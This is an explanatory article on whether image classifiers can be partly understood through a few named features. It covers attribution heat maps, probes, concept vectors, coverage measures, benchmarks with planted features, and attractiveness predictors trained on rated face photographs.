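# Can image classifiers be partly understood through a few salient features?

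## What it means to understand a classifier through a few features

An image classifier is a computer model that takes in an image and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "fire engine", or a score, such as a rating of how attractive people would find a face. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on many example images. No programmer specifies which properties of an image should count, so people who want to explain an output work backwards from the trained network. They often end up naming a few properties, saying for example that a face scored well because it is symmetrical, or that an animal was labeled "cat" because of its eyes.

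A salient feature is a property that a person can name and check in the picture. Much of the literature calls this a "concept". According to *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), people should attach similar meanings to a usable concept, its examples should look alike, and its presence should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. Anyone can check the first two requirements by looking at pictures, but the third is about the network, so it has to be measured.

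### From pixels to a score

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. ResNet-50, which Alain and Bengio (2016) studied in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, takes a grid of 224 × 224 positions with three colour values at each, about 150,000 numbers in all. Convolutional networks like ResNet-50 slide small windows of weights, called filters, across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by its weights and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have weights of −1 in its left column and +1 in its right. The products cancel over an evenly lit patch but add up to a large number over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, so the filter responds to vertical edges.

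The network then typically sets negative sums to zero, a step called ReLU. This gives each filter a sheet of values, called its feature map, and each value is called an activation. The filters of the next layer slide over the whole stack of feature maps, so they respond to combinations of the patterns that the previous layer detects. Zeiler and Fergus looked inside AlexNet, an early network of this type, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, covers this work.

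With depth the grid shrinks and the number of maps grows. ResNet-50 passes through 28 × 28 positions with 256 maps and finishes at 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 maps. In networks of this design the last step is simple. The network averages each final map over its positions, multiplies each average by a weight that belongs to the class in question, and adds the results. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write the score for class *c* as

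$$S^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), *Z* is the number of positions and $w_k^c$ is the weight from map *k* to the class. A classifier with many labels turns its class scores into probabilities. An attractiveness predictor can stop at a single score.

All of a classifier's arithmetic can be inspected, but none of it is labeled in English. An internal feature is a unit or a direction in the activations that responds to some pattern, and it may or may not match a word people use.

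### Attribution, probes and interventions

An attribution method scores how much each part of an image contributed to the output, usually as a heat map over the picture. Grad-CAM is one of the best known. It starts from the gradient, the rate at which the class score $y^c$ changes when an activation changes slightly. Averaging the gradient over all positions of a feature map gives that map's importance for the class:

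$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The method then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its importance, and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative values because they are likely to belong to other categories in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues report that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class they wanted to locate. For VGG, another common network, the map has 14 × 14 cells, which the software enlarges to cover the photograph.

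A map of this kind shows where the evidence is in an image, but not which property of that region the classifier used. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a cat that the network labels "tiger cat". The map highlights the cat, but its resolution is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Similarly, a bright patch over the eyes of a face could reflect eye size, eye colour, makeup or glasses. An explanation can also look plausible without matching what the network computes. Researchers test how closely the two match, which is called faithfulness, on classifiers whose features they already know.

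Probes start from a named property. A probe is a simple model that someone trains to read the property from the network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers of the form

$$f_k(h_k)=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k+b)$$

where $h_k$ stands for the activations at layer *k*, softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only *W* and *b*. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. On ResNet-50, probes for the object class had an error rate of 99% at the raw pixels and 31% at the last layer they measured, with a nearly steady fall in between.

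Everything the last layer holds about the picture was already in the pixels, but in a form that a linear model could not use. A successful probe therefore shows that a property is easy to extract at some point in the network, not that later layers use it. More powerful probes give even weaker evidence of use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use at all.

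Concept activation vectors go one step further and connect the property to the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, explain them with stripes and zebras. An analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, $v_C^l$, is the direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing towards "striped". For a zebra photograph *x*, the analyst computes how the zebra score would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

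$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the set of activations at layer *l*, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network from there to the score for class *k*. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If a step towards stripes raises the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Random photographs also produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random sets, and keep only concepts whose TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In their zebra tests, this removed some misleadingly high scores for "dotted", and "striped" ranked as the most important texture. The TCAV score measures only how often a concept raises the zebra score, so a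 concept that raises it very slightly in every photograph gets 1.0, the same as one that decides the classification.

An intervention changes one feature and measures how the output moves. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

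The "do" means that somebody adds the concept to the image *I* or removes it, rather than selecting images where it happens to occur. In their example, the presence of cars in a set of street photographs correlates 0.8 with the presence of bicycles. If the network recognises bicycles from the bicycles themselves, editing out the cars leaves the bicycle score virtually unchanged. The car is a confound, a property that accompanies the label without being what the label is about.

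Such edits produce counterfactual images, which differ from the original in one feature and otherwise stay as close to it as possible. This is simple for pasted cars, but most properties require a second network that generates images. Goyal and colleagues warn that this generator can pick up the same confounds, for instance by producing cars when someone requests bicycles. Researchers can instead intervene inside the classifier. Barez and colleagues describe replacing the activations of chosen components with reference values, letting the rest of the computation run as normal, and recording the change in the output. This avoids editing images, but the researcher must already know which components carry the feature.

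### Four questions and a measure of coverage

These tools give evidence on four questions that people often confuse, though answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether a feature is present in the network, which a probe can show. The second is whether the network uses the feature, which takes an intervention to establish. The third is how much of the output the feature accounts for, and the fourth is whether that explanation still holds on images that weren't used to produce it.

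For the question of how much, the measure is coverage: the share of the variation in a classifier's output that a given list of features accounts for. A researcher measures the named features in each image, runs the images through the network, and fits a regression that predicts the network's output from the features. Coverage is the R² of that regression,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\hat f_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

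where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for image *i*, $\hat f_i$ is the prediction from the named features alone, and $\bar f$ is the average output. What the features leave unexplained is the remainder. The regression has to target the network's own output. Regressing the ratings that people gave the same faces would describe the people, and a network can agree with people on average while it relies on other things.

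Published measures are similar to this one but don't quite match it. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a completeness score as the best accuracy obtainable from the concepts alone divided by the accuracy of the full network, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. If guessing gets 50%, the network 90% and the concepts 80%, completeness is 30/40, or 0.75. The score works for labels but is not very informative about ratings. The paper also includes a useful warning about adding features up. If an output depends on whether an odd or even number of independent coin-flip features is present, someone who knows all but one of the features can do no better than chance, so completeness stays at 0 until the last feature raises it to 1.

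*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) replaces accuracy with the smallest root-mean-square error that any function of the concepts can achieve in predicting the network's output. For a single score, dividing the square of this error by the score's variance gives the remainder, which is the fraction of the variance that the best possible regression on the concepts leaves unexplained. The paper defines every error relative to a particular distribution of images, and coverage has the same limitation.

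One tempting substitute is to measure how much of the variation in the activations a feature explains. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show why this can mislead. They describe a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on new data. Just before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the complicated one about 5%. Anyone ranking features by their share of the activations would have dismissed half of what the network did. (Terms vary, too: Barez and colleagues use "behavioural coverage" for the fraction of inputs on which an intervention has an effect above some threshold.)

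### A face score with known weights

An invented example makes the differences concrete. Suppose a network's score for a face is

score = 0.5 × eye size + 0.3 × skin evenness + remainder

with the score and both features standardised, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that eye size, skin evenness and the remainder are independent of each other. Independent contributions add their variances, so eye size covers 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance and skin evenness 0.3² = 0.09. Together they cover 34%, and the remainder makes up 66%.

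Whether 34% is a lot depends on the use. Guessing the average score for every face will typically be off by one standard deviation, and using both features reduces that error to √0.66, or 0.81 of a standard deviation, which is a modest gain. But if the scores follow a bell curve, ranking faces by the two features puts about 70% of random pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

Symmetry has no weight in the formula, but in these photographs it correlates 0.6 with skin evenness and with no other feature. It therefore correlates 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with the score. A probe can read symmetry from the activations, at least through skin evenness. A researcher who lists eye size and symmetry but not skin evenness will find that they cover 28% of the output, and may well be satisfied with that. Adding symmetry to a list that already includes skin evenness does not raise the coverage.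 Changing symmetry without changing the skin does not move the score, whereas changing eye size by one standard deviation moves it by 0.5.

The edit must change symmetry alone. If an editing tool makes faces more symmetrical but also smooths the skin by 0.6 of a standard deviation, the score will rise by 0.18 and the researcher will wrongly attribute the increase to symmetry. TCAV can fail in a similar way. The symmetrical faces that define the concept also have more even skin, so the concept vector can point partly towards skin evenness. A step along it would then raise the score of every face, giving symmetry a TCAV score of 1.0, the same as eye size.

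Goyal and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they switched a bar's colour. The TCAV score for colour was nevertheless 1.0.

The face example also shows why coverage can change on new images even when the network doesn't. Suppose a beauty filter has given everyone in a set of portraits the same smooth skin. Skin evenness no longer varies, so the variance of the score drops to 0.25 + 0.66 = 0.91. Eye size is now the only named feature that varies, and coverage falls from 34% to 27%. The correlation between symmetry and the score also disappears, even though every weight in the formula is still correct.

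### How short can the description be?

The unexplained 66% might come from one more feature that nobody has thought to measure, or from many small ones. People who disagree about whether classifiers are partly understandable tend to disagree about which of these is true, and about how much of the output an explanation has to recover to count as one.

One answer is that a short list of features captures most of what matters. Yeh and colleagues pursue this goal with a method that searches for a set of concepts that is as complete as possible, with each concept still meaningful to people. They criticize earlier work, saying that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be very insufficient for understanding the predictions. They also recognize that concepts could recover the classifier's output without helping anyone understand it, if the concepts themselves make no sense to people.

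Understanding what matters to a classifier can mean explaining only part of its output. Kim and colleagues write that an interpretation "need not be perfect", and one of their cases shows how an imperfect one can help. They examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, on a scale from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance at grade 1. A single named feature was thus enough to identify a plausible source of the error, without explaining the rest of the network. This is a good argument for naming features, but it doesn't measure how much of the network's behavior such features explain.

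The middle position is that named features capture a real part of the computation but leave a large remainder. Lampinen and colleagues, who are close to this position, think researchers can still infer a great deal from a network's internal activity. They doubt that this will add up to complete understanding, because the usual analyses favour some features over others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the experiments behind their argument and notes that many analyses prioritise whatever has high variance. If that holds for image classifiers generally, the features people find first will tend to be the simple ones, and the remainder will contain more than noise.

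Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, defend the most pessimistic answer, that trained networks may have no short description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but what it learns is held in millions of weights, and in their view nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at those weights. Their central idea is compressibility. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. No such list is known for Go, whose rules of good play are "heavy tailed", meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still carry a lot of information about how to play better. They expect object recognition to resemble Go, since the visual world is full of arbitrary facts (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns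 often hold them) that nobody could derive from principles. As evidence, they cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which did not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters and produced networks that people still could not read.

Lillicrap and Kording, writing mainly for neuroscientists, also consider an analogy that gives optimists hope. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure describe it well enough to predict its behavior accurately, so perhaps a few such variables could describe a brain or a network too. They object that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime.

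In the face example, a heavy tail could mean that the remaining 66% of the variance comes from a thousand independent features of equal weight. Each would then cover 0.066% of the variance, and getting from 34% to 90% would take about 850 of them. If the remainder came from one feature instead, finding that feature would be enough to explain it all.

The argument is weaker against partial understanding than against complete understanding. Lillicrap and Kording want a description from which someone could build a working network. A list that covers 34% fails that standard, and so would one that covers 80%. But they accept that a lossy description may be useful for prediction, and that someone may yet find a way to understand a network trained on ImageNet. Their examples are also broad tasks with many categories. Giving one rating to a cropped, front-facing portrait requires much less knowledge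 about the world, and how quickly the tail falls off for a network that does this has to be measured case by case.

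## Heat maps and probes tested on classifiers whose features are known

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right even if the network used something else, and *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias to accept such a map. A map can also highlight the branch when the network used the bird. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows which features the network used, so researchers test heat maps and probes on classifiers whose features they control.

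### Maps of networks with random weights

The simplest test is to destroy what a network has learned and check whether its heat maps change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working down towards the pixels. After each step they compared the new map with the original using rank correlation, which measures how similar the order of pixels by importance is in two maps, and SSIM, which measures how alike two images look.

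A plain gradient map shows how strongly the class score responds to a slight change in each pixel. These maps changed when the weights were randomized, and so did Grad-CAM's. Guided backpropagation, which computes a similar gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, failed the test. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight in the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

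Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the label.

Methods that multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The outline remains because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the map traces the digit.

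*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified this multiplication so that the outline largely disappears when the weights are random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test, because when a picture contains only one object, a map of what the network uses will look similar to a map of the edges. The paper therefore trained networks on pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, to label only one of them. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the test may be too weak to rank methods.

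Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to heat maps from a newer type of network and found that the maps changed considerably. A map that fails the check does not depend on the weights, so it cannot explain them. Passing means little, though, because a map could respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Planting a feature the network has to use

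A stricter test needs a network whose features are known. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class isn't enough, because the network can still recognise the class without it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared networks for which the relative importance of features was supposedly known, and found that some methods gave too much importance to the wrong features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) counters that a network trained to recognise backgrounds can ignore a foreground object even if it always accompanies the label. A heat map that leaves the object dark may then be correct.

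Their solution was to make the original labels useless. They took photographs of easily confused bird species, gave each photograph one of two labels at random, and altered only the photographs with the positive label. The alteration was a watermark, blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue or pixel noise. Since the birds now carried no information about the label, a network could beat guessing only by detecting the alteration. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them got more than 95% of the test images right. For these networks they calculated the share of a heat map's total importance that fell inside the region *F* where the alteration could appear:

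$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the importance of pixel *i* and *D* is the number of pixels. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide credit among parts of an image. It placed 69% of the importance inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would have placed 40% there, so SHAP did better than chance, but almost a third of its importance fell on pixels irrelevant to the label.

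The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think the network detects the watermark when it is there and defaults to the negative label otherwise, which leaves nothing in the picture to highlight. No method reliably found the less visible alterations, which are the ones people most need help finding.

Could the percentages in a heat map at least stand in for coverage? Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping each original label with probability *r* and flipping it otherwise. The birds alone then allow an accuracy of at most *r* (for *r* of 0.5 or more). Write *a*(*M*) for the accuracy using only the planted feature, *a*(*O*) for the accuracy using only the original picture, and *a*(∅) for guessing. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit, gives the planted feature

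$$v(M)=\tfrac12\big[a(M)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(O)\big]$$

For a perfect classifier, *a*(*M*) and *a*(*M* ∪ *O*) are both 1 and *a*(∅) is 0.5. Working out *v*(*O*) the same way and dividing by the total gives the planted feature a share of 1.5 − *a*(*O*), which is at least 1.5 − *r*. If *r* is 0.8, the planted feature should get at least 70% of the credit. The share SHAP gave the watermark fell as *r* rose, as it should, but the shares it gave the other alterations did not. So a heat map that puts 30% of its importance on the eyes is not evidence that the eyes account for 30% of the output.

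*FunnyBirds* (2023) provides 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Removing a part never turns one species into another, so a researcher can delete the beak, measure how the classifier's score changes, and compare that change with the importance an explanation gives to the beak. This tests explanations in terms of parts that people can name. But the parts are separate objects, unlike eye size and eye makeup, which occupy the same pixels of a face.

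### Finding a feature that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in these benchmarks, someone checking a real classifier usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in one class of images. Their networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded X-rays of knees, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers counted a network as relying on the planted feature only if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class it was planted in. The figure had to be under 10% for the comparison networks.

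On hand X-rays with the tag, the heat maps of networks that relied on the tag resembled an ideal map highlighting only the tag, with SSIM scores from 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of networks that ignored the tag also resembled that ideal map, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 for the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog breeds. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The methods were poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

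TCAV, the concept method that produced a false alarm about colour in Goyal and colleagues' bar experiment, did better here. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, it detected reliance on both, and it raised no false alarm for the comparison networks. It still had trouble detecting reliance on blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, its rankings for a tag-reliant network and a normal one were statistically indistinguishable.

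Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted feature, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. Each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, the midpoint of the scale, among people who weren't warned about planted features. Among people who were warned, it fell to 2 for those using TCAV and stayed at 3 for those using heat maps.

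Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores in this work are hard to interpret. They compared an ideal heat map, which highlighted exactly what a network used, with one that was pure noise. On the score for detecting a known planted feature, the ideal map got 1.000 and the noise map got 0.965. They instead trained a second classifier to predict from explanations whether a network relied on a planted feature. For each feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and held out 30 of each for testing.

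Using heat maps for small pictures of simple shapes, this second classifier was right about 80% of the time when the planted feature was a square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 84% to 90% even on pictures from the affected class that did not contain the planted feature. Heat maps therefore contain information about a network's reliance on spurious features that people often cannot see.

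This is consistent with the study of 200 people, because the second classifier learned from dozens of networks already labeled as relying on the same planted feature, while a person inspecting an unfamiliar network has no such examples. It is still unknown whether anyone can extract the information without them. Cardozo and colleagues also note that the field has no generally agreed way to compare explanation methods. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend that, before explaining a real network, practitioners train one that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

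### Features that a probe can read but the network does not use

Probes have been easier to test, because researchers can control every property of a drawn image. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew 100,000 images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify one of these properties while the other two varied independently, and then trained linear probes to predict all three.

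Probes could read much about an image's properties before the network was trained. In AlexNet with random weights, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Training made the property that the network had to classify easier to read and the other two harder, but probes still read those two with above-chance accuracy. Colour can therefore still be read from a network trained to classify shape, even though colour cannot help with that task.

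When colour and shape always went together in the training images, so that either was enough to predict the label, colour was almost perfectly readable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture went together, the networks favoured shape. Colour and shape have the same coverage on images where each predicts the other, so only images that separate them, such as a red triangle where the training images had only blue ones, can show which of them the network uses.

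Hermann and Lampinen compared the features a probe could read from a small network with the features the network used. They gave the network strings of 32 zeros and ones containing two features. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required comparing inputs with each other. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They measured how much the network used each feature by testing it on data in which only that feature still predicted the label. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature predicted the label only 80% of the time. A probe could read the easy feature fairly well even when it had no connection to the label, but could read the hard one reliably only when the network used it. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a simple property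 such as colour, but better evidence for a property that takes several steps to compute, at least in this small network.

Control tasks test whether a probe has learned the answer by itself. The researcher assigns arbitrary labels to the categories of images, trains the same kind of probe to predict them, and compares its accuracy with that of the original probe. If the two accuracies are close, the original result is weak evidence about the network. Probing an untrained network provides another baseline by measuring how much information the layers pass along before training. But a probe can beat both baselines on a property that the network never uses.

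Researchers can test whether a classifier uses a property by erasing it from the activations. If features are correlated, this can make an unused property look used. In the previous section's invented face score, symmetry has no weight but correlates 0.6 with skin evenness, so erasing everything that varies linearly with symmetry also removes some of the skin information. For a face whose symmetry is one standard deviation above average, the score falls by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Erasing can also miss a feature the classifier relies on, because if either of two features is enough for the output, removing just one changes nothing, as Zhou and colleagues point out about removing parts of an input.

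### Heat maps of 40 facial attributes

Faces are a harder case, because nobody knows beforehand which features a network trained on real portraits will use. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, studied networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "attractive". Many labels are lopsided; for instance, only 6.5% of the training faces wear glasses. The researchers trained one network on the data as they are and another with extra weight on the rarer answer.

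Each attribute has a single output, $z=\vec w^{\mathrm T}\vec\varphi+b$, where $\vec\varphi$ is the features from the last layer and *b* is a constant. The output counts as "yes" if *z* is above 0. Zhang and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM so that it also shows what pushes the output towards "no". They then marked the part of the face where they expected the evidence for each attribute, and calculated what share of the heat map fell inside it on 10,458 frontal test photographs. The table gives their results for four attributes.

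| Attribute | Faces labeled "yes" | Unbalanced network: "yes" / "no" answers | Balanced network: "yes" / "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48.0% | 0.556 / 0.547 | 0.554 / 0.651 |
| Young | 77.9% | 0.330 / 0.962 | 0.734 / 0.900 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.710 / 0.001 | 0.770 / 0.571 |
| Wearing a hat | 4.9% | 0.886 / 0.002 | 0.872 / 0.622 |

In the unbalanced network, the regular heat maps for the common answer were empty or highlighted the corners of the photograph when the attribute was among the most lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the constant *b* for these answers and uses the corners as a second constant, since their effect on the network is much the same in every photograph. For "Young", the common answer is "yes", and it still has the weaker map, so the pattern is not just a difference between "yes" and "no".

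They call the features behind the common answers dubious, which seems too harsh for glasses. The unbalanced network missed only 1.8% of the glasses and falsely reported them on 0.2% of the other faces. It is reasonable to assume that a face has no glasses unless something looks like glasses, and this matches what Zhou and colleagues suspected about missing watermarks. The same approach works badly for subtler attributes. The unbalanced network missed 68% of the faces labeled "narrow eyes". Balancing reduced this to 25% but raised false alarms from 2% to 17%.

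The researchers chose the expected regions by their own judgment, so a high share shows that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful. The share also depends heavily on the method. For faces that the unbalanced network labeled "attractive", Grad-CAM placed 95% of its map on the head, while Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, placed 6% there.

### Why "where" does not say "what"

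Looking through thousands of heat maps is slow and subjective. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, summarise them over 19 regions, including the skin, each eye, each lip, the hair, earrings and the background. For region *r* they calculate

$$\mathrm{IoR}_r=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i\frac{\sum_{h,w}G_i(h,w)\,M_{i,r}(h,w)}{\sum_{h,w}M_{i,r}(h,w)}$$

where $G_i$ is the heat map of photograph *i*, $M_{i,r}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and $N_r$ is the number of photographs that contain the region. Dividing by the region's area keeps large regions from winning by size alone.

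To test the method, Sarridis and colleagues selected training photographs in which gender or age coincided with another attribute 99% of the time. In one set, 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore lipstick. The method ranked the planted attribute's region first in 6 of 12 tests, and 2.25 out of 19 on average. Lips came first for lipstick, but glasses came only sixth in the gender test, behind regions such as the eyes, eyebrows and nose. When two attributes coincided with the label, the better-ranked one ranked 1.25 on average and the other 6.67.

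It is hard to tell whether these ranks are errors. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Sarridis and colleagues left the original labels intact, so the networks could still recognise gender from the rest of the face. They acknowledge that a network may not use the planted attribute. A low rank for the second attribute could mean that FaceX missed it or, as they suggest, that the network needed only the easier one.

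Even when Grad-CAM highlights the correct region, the heat map does not identify the feature, because it sums over the feature maps and doesn't show how much each one contributed. Suppose one feature map responds to large eyes, with an activation of 2 and an importance of 0.5, and another responds to eye makeup, with an activation of 4 and an importance of 0.25. Each adds 1 to the heat map over the eyes. A network that uses only eye size would produce the same bright patch as one that uses only makeup, or one that responds to the contrast between the eyes and the surrounding skin.

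Sarridis and colleagues recognise this limit and also display the most important image patches for each region. For a gender classifier trained on faces where blond hair was correlated with the label, the summary map can only point to the hair, but the patches can show that it is blond. This works when the patches have one obvious property in common. Twenty patches of large, dark-lined eyes would not show whether size, makeup or contrast mattered, because every patch would have all three. To separate them, someone has to enlarge the eyes without changing the makeup or contrast and measure how the score changes.

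## Attractiveness ratings predicted from facial measurements and from pixels

An attractiveness predictor learns from people's ratings of photographs. Before editing faces to see what such a network responds to, researchers can check how well a few facial measurements, such as jaw width and eye spacing, predict the ratings. If these measurements predict the ratings almost perfectly, a network has little else to learn. If they are much less accurate, a network that predicts the ratings well must be using something other than those measurements.

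### Eighteen ratios against deep networks

*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of portraits that is now a common benchmark for this task. It contains 5,500 front-on photographs of people aged 15 to 60 with neutral expressions: 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, 750 white women and 750 white men. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 scored the faces from 1 to 5, and models have to predict each face's average score. Software placed 86 landmarks on each face, including around the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, and volunteers corrected them by hand.

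Liang and colleagues used the landmarks to calculate 18 ratios of facial distances. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2015) also used 18 geometric features in *SCUT-FBP*, a smaller forerunner with 500 Asian women. They took 17 of the features from earlier work, added the height from the hairline to the midpoint between the eyebrows, and described the list as based on traditional Chinese standards of beauty.

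Liang and colleagues used several kinds of regression to predict the ratings from the ratios. They also tried texture measurements from Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a certain width and direction, and trained three deep networks on the pixels. The table gives results for the whole dataset. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, and the last column is the root-mean-square error on the five-point scale.

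| Model | Correlation with ratings | Share of variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ratios, linear regression | 0.595 | 35% | 0.55 |
| 18 ratios, Gaussian regression | 0.674 | 45% | 0.51 |
| Texture at the landmarks, Gaussian regression | 0.747 | 56% | 0.46 |
| AlexNet | 0.863 | 75% | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.890 | 79% | 0.32 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.900 | 81% | 0.30 |

Guessing the average score for every face would give an error of about 0.69, so the ratios remove roughly a quarter of the error and the best network removes more than half. Texture sampled on a regular grid has a reported correlation of 0.807, which is hard to reconcile with its error of 0.51, no better than that of the ratios. The comparison between ratios and networks slightly favors the ratios, because each ratio model was trained on 90% of the faces and each network on only 80%. Networks have improved since then.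 The best result on this dataset in a table that Rao, Luximon and Zhang (2026) compiled for *DisFace3DNet* is a correlation of 0.939, which explains 88% of the variance.

The ratios predict ratings somewhat better within a single group. For Asian women, their correlation with the ratings is 0.68 to 0.71, depending on the type of regression, so they account for 46% to 50% of the variance. For Asian men, the correlation is 0.63 to 0.69. Pooling the groups probably makes the predictions worse because the same ratio can matter differently in different groups, and the list of ratios doesn't include the face's group.

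Shape and texture measurements also overlap a great deal. On the 500 faces of the forerunner, the best ratio model explained 37% of the variance, the best texture model 40%, and a model with both 42%, compared with the 77% they would have explained together without any overlap. A network trained on 400 of these faces and tested on the other 100 explained about 67%, averaged over five random splits.

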